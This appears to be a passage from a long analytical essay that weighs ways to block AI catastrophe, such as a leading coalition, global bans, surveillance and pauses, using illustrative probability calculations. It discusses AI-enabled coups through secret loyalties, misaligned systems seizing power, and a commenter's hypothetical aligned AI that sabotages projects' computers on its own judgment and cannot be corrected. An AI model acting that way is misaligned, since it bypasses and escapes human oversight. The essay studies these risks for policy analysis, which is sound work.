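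Policing good enough to catch nearly anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to restrain states could protect a vulnerable world in general. To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and says little about the drawbacks of these remedies because they are already well known.

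### A company, a coalition or an AI

A single company or state could act fastest because it would have to persuade the fewest people, but this also means the fewest people could stop it from making a mistake.

A coalition would be slower but might be easier for other countries to accept. Dario Amodei has proposed one in several essays. In the 2024 version, quoted in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, "even just a temporary one", use it to achieve military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) added that a coalition with "predominance" in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

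Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally, every country would eventually join. The coalition would not start as a singleton, because it could not overrule its members or control the countries outside it.

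It might also be hard to hold together, because allies that can suddenly lose access to AI models have a reason to build their own. On 12 June, the day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its best models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

The stabilizer could also be an aligned AI. One commenter under KatjaGrace's post imagined an AI that lets human development continue normally and steps in only to block existential catastrophes. It might sabotage a dangerous project's computers without harming anyone. It could watch far more than any government, and it would have no career or fortune to protect. But if its builders got its goals wrong, nobody could correct it afterward.

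### What the leader would have to do

To block the misalignment route, the leader would have to find and stop every project in the world that might build a dangerous system. This would get harder as training became cheaper. Counting chips might be enough at first, but later the leader might have to monitor researchers or ordinary computers.

Blocking the misuse route would require the kind of policing Bostrom describes, and it would have to work everywhere. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that failed to police its territory would endanger all the others.

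Better policing would not end the danger of war. Bostrom thinks it could make war worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. The leader would also have to disarm the major powers or make it pointless for them to attack one another. Amodei's coalition could not do this while nuclear-armed rivals remained outside it, unless its weapons could reliably defeat theirs.

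Even if a coalition ensured that no rogue AI was at large, no terrorist could make a virus and no country threatened another, this would not preserve people's influence over their institutions. Firms and governments could still replace people with AI, which would remove what Kulveit and colleagues see as these institutions' main reason to serve the public. A peaceful world also needs fewer soldiers, and a government without foreign rivals has less reason to keep its people productive and loyal. Success against the other dangers could therefore speed up gradual disempowerment.

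A singleton would at least have the power to prevent this. It could, for example, limit the competition that pushes firms to replace people. But its rulers would have to want to, and they would be protecting other people's power at the expense of their own. As safeguards, Amodei proposes making autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, and giving anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's. These measures would make it harder for a government to abuse its citizens, but they would not make the government depend on its citizens.

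An aligned AI that rules well but that nobody can replace is still a catastrophe if "catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, though not on Cappelen and colleagues' narrower definition.

### Five premises and their combined probability

Early stabilization by a well-meaning leader depends on five premises:

1. **Lead.** The leader gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else.
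2. **Alignment.** Its AI systems do what it intends.
3. **Good intentions.** It wants to protect everyone, and not only to win.
4. **Restraint.** It still wants this once nobody can stop it.
5. **Acceptance.** The other powers agree or submit, without a catastrophic war.

Suppose that the lead has a 30% chance. Give 50% each to alignment, to good intentions that survive success (counting intentions and restraint as one condition), and to acceptance. Then

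0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375,

or less than 4%. These are illustrative numbers, and the result depends partly on how one divides up the conditions. Giving intentions and restraint 50% each would halve it to 1.9%, although nothing about the world would have changed.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because the premises may make one another more likely. A leader that is years ahead has time to make its systems safe, and its rivals have less hope of resisting. Engineers who can make AI obey reliably may also be able to make it refuse to help with a coup. If the lead made alignment 70% likely, and good intentions and acceptance were then 60% and 80% likely, the product would be about 10%. Some conditions may also substitute for others. Soares notes that good enough technical solutions might make teamwork inside the leading organisation or coordination between countries less important.

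But the premises can also undermine one another. A company may get ahead by skipping safety work. People who are eager to take control of the world may be the least willing to give it up, and other countries have the most to fear from a lead large enough to disarm them. If the chance of getting the lead is 30% and the later premises have chances of 25%, 40% and 50%, the chance that all four hold falls to 1.5%. Even if the later premises were certain, it could not exceed 30%.

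Amodei's coalition may find it especially hard to win acceptance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic, with democracies walling themselves off from autocracies, and rivals may well see it the same way. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI, because it might disable an enemy's warning satellites. A government that shared this doubt would have reason to act before the coalition was ready. To address this, Amodei proposes making membership attractive enough that countries would rather join than compete.

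### Why alignment has to come first

The second premise assumes that one of the four routes is already partly closed. The leader must have solved alignment, at least for its own systems, before it can use them to protect anyone. Someone who thinks alignment has a 20% chance of being solved therefore cannot give this kind of early stabilization more than a 20% chance. This defeater is most useful to someone who trusts the leader's engineers but worries about careless latecomers, terrorists and wars.

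Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He still thinks developers are not on course to meet that standard, because an AI that can stop every rival can also do enormous harm, and people cannot practice its first dangerous use beforehand.

A government might need less powerful AI than a private laboratory, since it already has police, soldiers and some control over the supply of chips. Weaker systems that help inspectors find hidden data centres might be enough. But this would work only where other governments cooperated or were too weak to resist, so it would depend less on AI and more on diplomacy or force.

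Tegmark argues that seeking a lead makes the AI less likely to be aligned, because if democracies race for AGI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because everyone loses if either side builds AGI before anybody can control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wants countries to develop controllable AI tools and hold back AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers must.

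Amodei's 2026 proposal partly answers this objection. It calls for outside testing of powerful models for risks including loss of control, and would let governments block releases that are too dangerous. But a government might hesitate to block its own best model if it thought China would take the lead as a result.

### The lead that nobody has

In late 2026, two commentators writing within about a week of each other called AI a two-horse race, but they named different pairs of companies. Parekh had Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck", with the same score for their models. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thought OpenAI was in a financial trap and saw the race as between Anthropic and Google. At least three developers were therefore near the front, with Chinese companies close behind. By August of that year, the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could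 already do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*.

Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Raschka put the Chinese lag at about three months, and no public evidence suggests the true gap is several years.

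Defenders of the idea can reply that the lead might appear suddenly. If AI can design better AI, the first developer to automate its research could get far ahead of everyone else, which Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be training its own successors as early as summer 2027.

If a rival is three months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, the leader will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace by the time the rival reaches the same point. That is not far short of Amodei's three years. But METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was a speed-up of about 1.9 times, which would turn a three-month lead into less than six months of progress. The rival's research may be speeding up too, or its spies may steal the new model.

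The leader would also need time to make its systems safe. Soares thinks a longer technical lead matters because it might give a developer three years instead of six months to work on alignment after reaching AGI. In the example, a three-month pause for safety work before research sped up would use up the whole lead. Turning better AI into military power would take more time, since even very capable software cannot build a drone factory quickly.

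Another reply is that the leading projects could merge, or the American government could combine them. Either would end their rivalry and pool their chips and researchers. There was little sign of either in 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement among developers even to slow down, though the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Any merger would also have to satisfy competition law.

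Merging American companies would not by itself lengthen their lead over China, because Chinese models would be just as close behind. To lengthen the lead, the merged project would have to speed up greatly, or chip controls would have to work much better than they have. China could also join the project, which would remove the most dangerous rival. But that would require an agreement between the two governments, which early stabilization was supposed to make unnecessary.

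## Blocking conditions that create dangers of their own

A leader powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project would also be powerful enough to oppress everyone. Other blocking conditions have similar side effects, because most of them work by giving some people power over others. Whether such a condition is worth having depends partly on how large the original danger is.

### When a remedy adds more risk than it removes

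A condition makes the world safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. If the baseline risk is b, and the condition removes a share r of it but adds a new risk a, then

new total ≈ b × (1 − r) + a.

Suppose that worldwide enforcement of AI limits would remove 90% of the baseline risk but add five percentage points of its own, mostly from tyranny. Someone who puts the baseline at 20% should expect the total risk to fall to about 7%, while someone who puts it at 4% should expect it to rise to about 5.4%. Enforcement reduces the total only if the baseline is above about 5.6%, which is five points divided by 90%. These two people could therefore agree on everything about enforcement and still rationally disagree about whether to have it, because their baseline estimates differ.

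The break-even point is higher if the remedy might fail. A tyrant could still use a surveillance network that missed the one dangerous project. If enforcement has only an even chance of working but creates its dangers either way, it removes 45% of the baseline risk on average, and the break-even baseline risk doubles to about 11%.

In a 2008 post for Econlib about a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear that any of the other threats, including AI, was more dangerous to his readers than flying. One reader replied that death from AI seemed orders of magnitude more likely than death in a plane crash. If the danger is as low as Caplan suggested, hardly any remedy could justify even a small risk of tyranny, though some might if the reader is right.

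### Global enforcement and lasting tyranny

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of the book, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He worried that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for creating a world government, and suggested that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats.

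Caplan starts from how such regimes have ended. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, summarises his account as saying that they either lost a war or softened under a new leader, as the Soviet Union did when Khrushchev succeeded Stalin. New leaders softened partly because they knew that people in freer countries lived better. In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), Caplan described the dilemma this creates, which is that while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see something of them or fall dangerously far behind.

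A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals. Nobody could invade it, its future leaders would have no better government to compare it with, and, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out, people it harmed could not move elsewhere. AI might also solve the problem of succession, since a dictator could leave enforcement to systems that never age and whose goals never change.

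As safeguards, Caplan proposes protecting individual liberties, teaching people about past totalitarian regimes and keeping countries politically separate. Keeping countries separate rules out a world government but not every kind of enforcement. The treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, for example, would leave its members independent and free to withdraw, and would give the United States and China each a veto. These terms address much of Caplan's worry but make the treaty easier to block or abandon.

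Caplan's 5% averages over futures with and without a world government, so it's the wrong figure for the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world government has a 20% chance of forming, and that lasting tyranny has a 17% chance if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of tyranny is then 5%, but creating a world government raises the chance from 2% to 17%, an increase of 15 percentage points. Caplan's 5% also covers a thousand years, while many estimates of AI risk cover a few decades.

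80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, because few long-lasting regimes would be truly perpetual. But Caplan was estimating the chance of a regime that lasts a thousand years, so part of the disagreement comes from estimating different things. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but says it is unsure how to weigh the two.

### Stabilization that becomes a coup

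To stop every rival, a well-meaning leader would need AI that can overpower people who resist, which is also what someone plotting a coup would need. Until now a coup has needed the help of many people, any of whom could refuse or give the plan away. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty before the government starts using them. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

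Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI refuse to help with coups, to let auditors look for secret loyalties, and to share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions. These safeguards should work fairly well against a rogue executive or general, but less well against the people in charge of the whole project, who could rewrite the rules and choose the auditors.

The safeguards also hinder stabilization. A leader might want its AI to disable a laboratory in a country that had never agreed to any limits, but an AI trained never to help anyone seize power might refuse. If engineers made an exception for such missions, someone plotting a coup would try to present it as one of them.

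A failed attempt at stabilization could also reopen the misalignment route. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to take power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take it themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could hardly ask other people to control it.

### War over chips and data centres

Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. If China cannot buy the best of these chips, it would lose less than its rivals from a war that destroyed the factories. A Chinese government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might even see their destruction as an advantage. The United States would have a strong reason to defend the factories, and both it and China have nuclear weapons.

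One safeguard is to make more of the chips outside Taiwan, and TSMC already produces some advanced chips in Arizona. This reduces what anyone could gain by attacking Taiwan, but it takes years and might make the United States less willing to defend the island. The chips would also be harder to control if factories spread to many countries. Another option is to sell China more chips so that it has more to lose, but this would give up much of the control the policy was meant to achieve.

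Deterrence by threatened sabotage could start a war by mistake. Innocent breakdowns in training runs could disguise real sabotage, but they could also look like attacks. Suppose a national project has 20 serious breakdowns a year, and its government has a 1% chance of wrongly blaming a rival for each one. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could help if each government believes the other's denials.

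### Surveillance that outlives its purpose

Policing that might catch every would-be mass murderer would also be useful to a dictator. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes Bostrom's remark that, in some scenarios, worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents a dangerous technology. People would have to accept the surveillance before they could see the danger, and it would be ready for a later ruler to use.

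Even honest operators of a surveillance system would have to intrude on many innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing a mass attack, and that the system spots 99% of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about 8 million innocent people, and the police would need the power to search everyone it flagged. Better software would reduce the mistakes, but a dictator doesn't need it, because a system too inaccurate to stop terrorists may still frighten people out of protesting.

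80,000 Hours suggests developing surveillance that is more compatible with privacy and public oversight. For instance, an AI monitor might report signs of weapon-making and immediately delete everything else. That would keep officials from snooping through people's data, but it wouldn't protect people from a government that could change what the software looks for.

Monitoring materials is safer than monitoring people, because a dictator could learn little about who is organising a protest from a register of AI chips or a rule that suppliers must screen DNA orders. But such checks work only while building dangerous AI takes many chips and making dangerous viruses takes unusual supplies. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's argument, replied that Bostrom was analysing surveillance, not recommending it as a cure for everything. The reader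 also noted that very good vaccines or protective equipment could be enough against a biological threat. Where such defences work, they are better than surveillance because they can't be used to find dissidents.

### A safety success that prevents a ban

One blocking condition can also prevent another. In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology saves a city in 2030, but this prevents a ban that might have saved humanity in 2040. They conclude that work on preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because it makes a ban less likely. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Any given accident might hardly change the chance of a ban, and preventing it spares its victims.

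Cappelen and colleagues recommend putting more effort into what they call accident leveraging, which means preparing to use an accident or near miss to win a ban on dangerous research. Campaigners would blame the whole industry rather than a few careless companies. The researchers add that people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer laws that make developers pay for harm afterwards to laws that require a licence before release, because licences would prevent more accidents.

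By this reasoning, if an accident would kill 500,000 people and extinction would kill 8 billion, allowing the accident minimises expected deaths as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 16,000. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, so the calculation is a poor reason to allow the accident. The accident might start a war, or lead to the kind of failed ban that Grossi fears, which leaves people with outdated ways of overseeing AI.

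Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means to save other people. On some moral views, it would be more acceptable to loosen the rules for economic growth while merely foreseeing accidents. But survival would then depend on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not so bad that it ended humanity. Vredenburgh also notes that dangers that build up slowly may produce no accident until it is too late, so campaigners against gradual disempowerment would have no accident to point to in time.

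Cappelen and colleagues reply to other critics that leveraging accidents does not mean causing them, or even allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This is a good defence of campaigning after a disaster, but a less convincing defence of choosing weaker rules because they prevent fewer disasters.

Safety work and a ban conflict less if a prevented accident can serve as a warning. If the developer in the Crucial Scenario had to report the near miss, governments would get much of the evidence that a destroyed city would have given them, without the deaths. They would probably react less strongly to a report than to an actual disaster, but a law requiring such reports would let safety work and the campaign for a ban support each other.

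### The climber who is bound to fall

A more general argument against safety work comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*. Imagine that a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that safety work may do the same for AI, on four premises:

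1. A serious failure, for example one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

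An optimist could reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety needs precision while destruction does not, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. They add that even if safety and danger grow equally fast, their relative strength will fluctuate, and disaster will follow the first time danger is stronger. The later that happens, the worse the disaster will be.

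The optimist's position is demanding. Suppose that without safety work AI soon fails and kills 20,000 people, while with safety work any failure comes later and kills 5 million. Assuming no other failure follows the early one, safety work reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99.6% chance of preventing the later failure altogether.

But people may go on building AI after a small disaster. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack bigger, because that attack now hits the town. They answer that AI is different because nobody knows that the later disasters are bound to happen, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that AI that seems safe may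 attract more money and so bring the final disaster sooner.

Both possibilities fit into the example. Let s be the chance that safety work prevents the large failure for good, and q the chance that a small disaster makes people stop before it. Expected deaths are then

with safety work: (1 − s) × 5,000,000
without it: 20,000 + (1 − q) × 5,000,000.

Safety work is better unless the chance that a small disaster prevents a big one (q) exceeds the chance that safety work does (s) by more than 0.4 percentage points. Since small accidents rarely change policy, the argument against safety work looks weak to anyone who gives safety work a reasonable chance of succeeding. Someone who thinks safety work is nearly hopeless should take the argument more seriously.

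The third premise also fails for some kinds of safety work. A reader discussing *AI Safety* on LessWrong objected that the main safety measure many people want is a pause, which is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say their argument might support bans on some research or limits on hardware. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea even if the handles let her climb higher, because she could grab them to slow her fall.

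Limiting the damage can still backfire if it makes the date of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until AI fails. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125.

### Restrictions that weaken defences

Limits on who may develop AI can weaken people's defences against it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions concentrate power and make societies less resilient. If governments license only two or three developers, for example, most hospitals and banks will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Defenders would also have fewer tools, while criminals could keep using models they had already stolen or downloaded.

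This objection is strongest against rules that let a few companies go ahead while keeping others out. A halt that applied to everyone would not give any company exclusive access to better AI, though it would give a lot of power to inspectors. The halt could also leave existing models available to defenders and give them time to catch up.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government that isn't sure whether AI is normal has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose that strict limits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points if AI is not normal, and raise it by 3 points if AI is normal. The limits would then reduce the overall risk if the government thought the chance that AI is not normal was more than one in six.

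## How long a blocking condition must last

A government that accepts the side effects of a blocking condition also needs to know how long the condition will last, because a condition that soon fails may only postpone the danger.

### How small yearly risks add up

A condition's hazard rate is the chance that it fails this year if it has held until now. If the rate in year t is hₜ, the chance that the condition lasts n years is

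(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

| Hazard rate | Lasts 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% every year | 98% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% every year | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 86% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% at first, 0.5% after 100 years, 0.1% after 900 | 83% | 50% | 9% | 3% |

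A condition with a 1% chance of failing each year will probably last two decades, but almost certainly not a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its chance of failing each year must stay at about 0.01%.

A falling rate can change this. If the rate is 1% a year for ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, 0.25% for the ten after that, and so on, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 20 percentage points, and the condition has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. The rate in the table's last row, which is 1/(100 + t) t years from now, falls too slowly. Those risks add up without limit, so the condition almost certainly fails eventually.

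People who quote very different risks may have different periods in mind. At a constant hazard rate, a 5% chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years becomes an 87% chance over the next 3,000.

### Safety for thousands of years

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want humanity to survive for a few thousand years, which explains much of their pessimism about overseeing powerful AI. Small risks add up over so long a period, and AI may keep getting more powerful until old safeguards stop working. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that oversight would have to be nearly perfect, and call this the "perfection barrier".

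AI might also help people improve the safeguards. The "equilibrium fluctuation" objection is that danger will still sometimes get ahead of safety, for example when AI gains a new ability, and that over enough time one of these episodes will probably be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that such an episode comes every 20 years and has a 2% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving all 150 episodes in 3,000 years would be about 5%. But if each episode were 10% less likely to destroy humanity than the one before, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving them forever.

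The argument therefore works only if later episodes stay about as dangerous as early ones. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to keep creating new dangers, because researchers who have a safe system will go on to build a stronger one. They suggest that the makers of a perfectly controlled system could gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and might not resist doing so in the long run.

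Whether the danger recurs also matters. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder distinguishes risks that people run every year from a transition risk that they run once. If superintelligence poses mainly a transition risk, and the first such system reliably protects people from later ones, most of the danger comes at the start and the length of the period hardly matters.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same long horizon to bans. They note that none of the accidents they cite as precedents, such as the Hindenburg fire of 1937, has shaped technology over a thousand years. But these accidents are too recent to have done so. The lack of examples means that nobody has shown how to make a technology ban last that long, but it does not show that doing so is impossible.

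### Whether the danger is temporary

Many people who think the risk of human extinction is high today expect it to fall later. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Like the astronomer Carl Sagan, Ord thinks humanity has gained power faster than wisdom, and he hopes it will grow more prudent, patient and united. If this "time of perils" is short, a blocking condition only has to last until it ends.

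David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, finds little evidence for this. If new technology made the world dangerous, more powerful technology might make it more dangerous. Thorstad also doubts that wisdom would help enough. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, the joint government would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might take extinction twenty times as seriously. But risk would have to fall by much more than that for the hypothesis to hold. The length of the dangerous period also matters a great deal. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two dangerous centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

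Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more formal argument. He models a society that spends more on safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose. Under some assumptions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that countries tend to leave spending on global safety to one another, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. If so, the model comes close to assuming the rapidly falling hazard rate it was meant to explain.

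Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a similar possibility in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), arguing that AGI could allow institutions to last for millions of years or more. An institution run by AI would avoid the problem of succession. It could also keep a detailed record of its goals in many places, correct any copying errors, and regularly check its AI systems against the original. It would still need enough power to fend off every rival.

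Holden Karnofsky had made a similar claim, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest parts of a larger argument because it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues go into much more detail, though mostly about what would be technically possible rather than what is likely. This kind of stability would help a well-meaning leader or a tyrant more than it would help a ban, because it depends on AI that a ban would forbid.

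### What would end each condition

One new idea could end a technical plateau, and nobody could make the world forget it. A plateau that has lasted a long time is less likely to end in any given year, since researchers have presumably tried the easier ideas. But that yearly chance may fall too slowly for the plateau to last thousands of years. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a breakthrough next year is 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. By that rule, a plateau that had already lasted about a century would have a 9% chance of lasting another thousand years. Being much more confident would require believing that dangerous AI may be impossible. The probability that a plateau lasts thousands of years is only slightly higher than the probability that nobody can ever build such AI.

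A ban fails when one capable country breaks it and the others do not stop that country in time. Suppose 50 countries could build dangerous AI and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The ban then has about a 5% chance of failing each year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and a 37% chance of lasting twenty years. The yearly chance of failure would rise as training got cheaper and more countries could afford it.

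Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), adds that a new government might pull out of a ban, and that secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre. At one estimated rate of progress, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. But a ban, unlike a plateau, can be repaired. If governments caught and stopped nine in ten of the violations in the example, the yearly chance of failure would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

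Chip control weakens as AI needs fewer chips, so its hazard rate probably rises. Slow adoption offers protection only until adoption is complete. If one leader has disarmed everyone else, the main threats to that leader's control are a coup or a struggle over the succession. This condition's hazard rate is the most likely to fall quickly, if AI can do what Finnveden and colleagues describe.

### What happens when a pause ends

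A temporary ban might do harm when it ends because of overhang, the unused improvements that build up while developers wait. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (Heninger, 2023) describes a hypothetical five-year ban on stronger AI during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, companies could immediately train much larger models than before, and AI might improve extremely fast until it is back on its old trend.

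AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two possibilities for what happens after a pause in AI development. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a five-year pause delays everything by five years, or developers might catch up to where they would have been without the pause. The essay puts the truth somewhere between the two. Suppose AI normally advances one step a year. In the first year after a five-year pause, developers would take one step at the old rate, or six if they caught up fully within that year. Even if they caught up, no step would come earlier than it would have without the pause. The harm is that people would have about two months, instead of a year, to test each new system and adapt to it.

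Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, partly because they learn by doing. A training run of 10²⁸ operations will go better if the same developer did one of 10²⁷ a year before. Heninger looked for overhang in the history of other technologies and found almost none. Follow-up discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* mentions land speed records, and perhaps the American navy between the world wars, as partial cases. The rarity of examples is mildly reassuring, but *Cruxes for overhang* says there is probably no close parallel to an AI pause.

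Governments could reduce overhang by limiting chips as well as training, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. AI Impacts also suggests raising a limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a more extreme danger, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers and nobody can enforce any limit.

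### Short-lived conditions that buy time

A condition does not have to last for thousands of years if something else can take over from it. A short-lived condition can hold off the danger while people prepare a lasting one. For example, a plateau might give governments time to agree on a ban, and a ban might give researchers time to solve alignment. Carlsmith calls a global pause a "way-station" for this reason, and thinks it needs a next step.

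The value of a pause depends on how much it raises the chance of a lasting solution. If that chance were 40% without a pause and 60% after a twenty-year pause, the pause would be worth 20 percentage points. If people wasted most of the time and the chance rose only to 42%, the pause would be worth a tenth as much.

Other dangers continue during a pause. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential catastrophes that do not involve AI, which comes to about 2% over twenty years. If a lasting solution would also end those dangers, the pause that raises the chance to 60% brings a net gain of about 19 percentage points, and the one that raises it to 42% brings a net gain of about 1. A pause in which people learned nothing would do slight harm because it would prolong those dangers without improving the chance of a solution.

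A relay can work even if its first condition is fragile. If a 20-year pause has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would hold for about 16 years on average. If each year it holds adds one percentage point to the chance of a lasting solution, it would deliver about four fifths of the benefit of a full 20 years. A ban with the same yearly risk of collapse would have practically no chance of lasting a thousand years.

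Progress on safety would probably be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. Pausing too early might achieve little and make people less willing to pause again.

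These results count only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die of age or illness during a long wait. If superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it at once would be better for them than never building it, even with up to a 97% chance that it kills everyone. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and thinks a delay of at least a few years, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile.

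In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, with a 60% chance of success and a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

How long the first condition must last also depends on what people plan to do with the time. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the alignment research, which might make a pause of a few years very useful. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing that to take more than a decade, and doubts that governments could police research on algorithms well enough to sustain a pause for decades.

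## Low risk estimates that depend on one blocking condition

People who think AI catastrophe is very unlikely seldom say how much of their confidence depends on a single blocking condition. One can often work this out by comparing their estimate with what it would be if the condition failed.

### Working backwards from an estimate

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4%, mainly because she expects AI progress to stall. If it doesn't stall, she puts the chance at 20%. If a stall would prevent catastrophe completely, all of her 0.4% comes from futures without a stall. She must therefore give those futures a probability of 0.4 ÷ 20 = 2%, which makes her 98% sure of a stall.

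In general, if x is her estimate for the case where condition D fails,

P(D) = (x − P(C)) / (x − leak).

The table gives the result when there is no leak.

| Overall estimate | 5% if the condition fails | 20% if it fails | 50% if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 97.6% sure | 99.4% sure | 99.8% sure |
| 0.4% | 92% sure | 98% sure | 99.2% sure |
| 2% | 60% sure | 90% sure | 96% sure |

A leak raises the confidence she needs, because it uses up part of her 0.4%. With a leak of 0.2%, she has to be 99% sure of the stall. If she relies on several conditions, any one of which would be enough, the 98% is her confidence that at least one holds.

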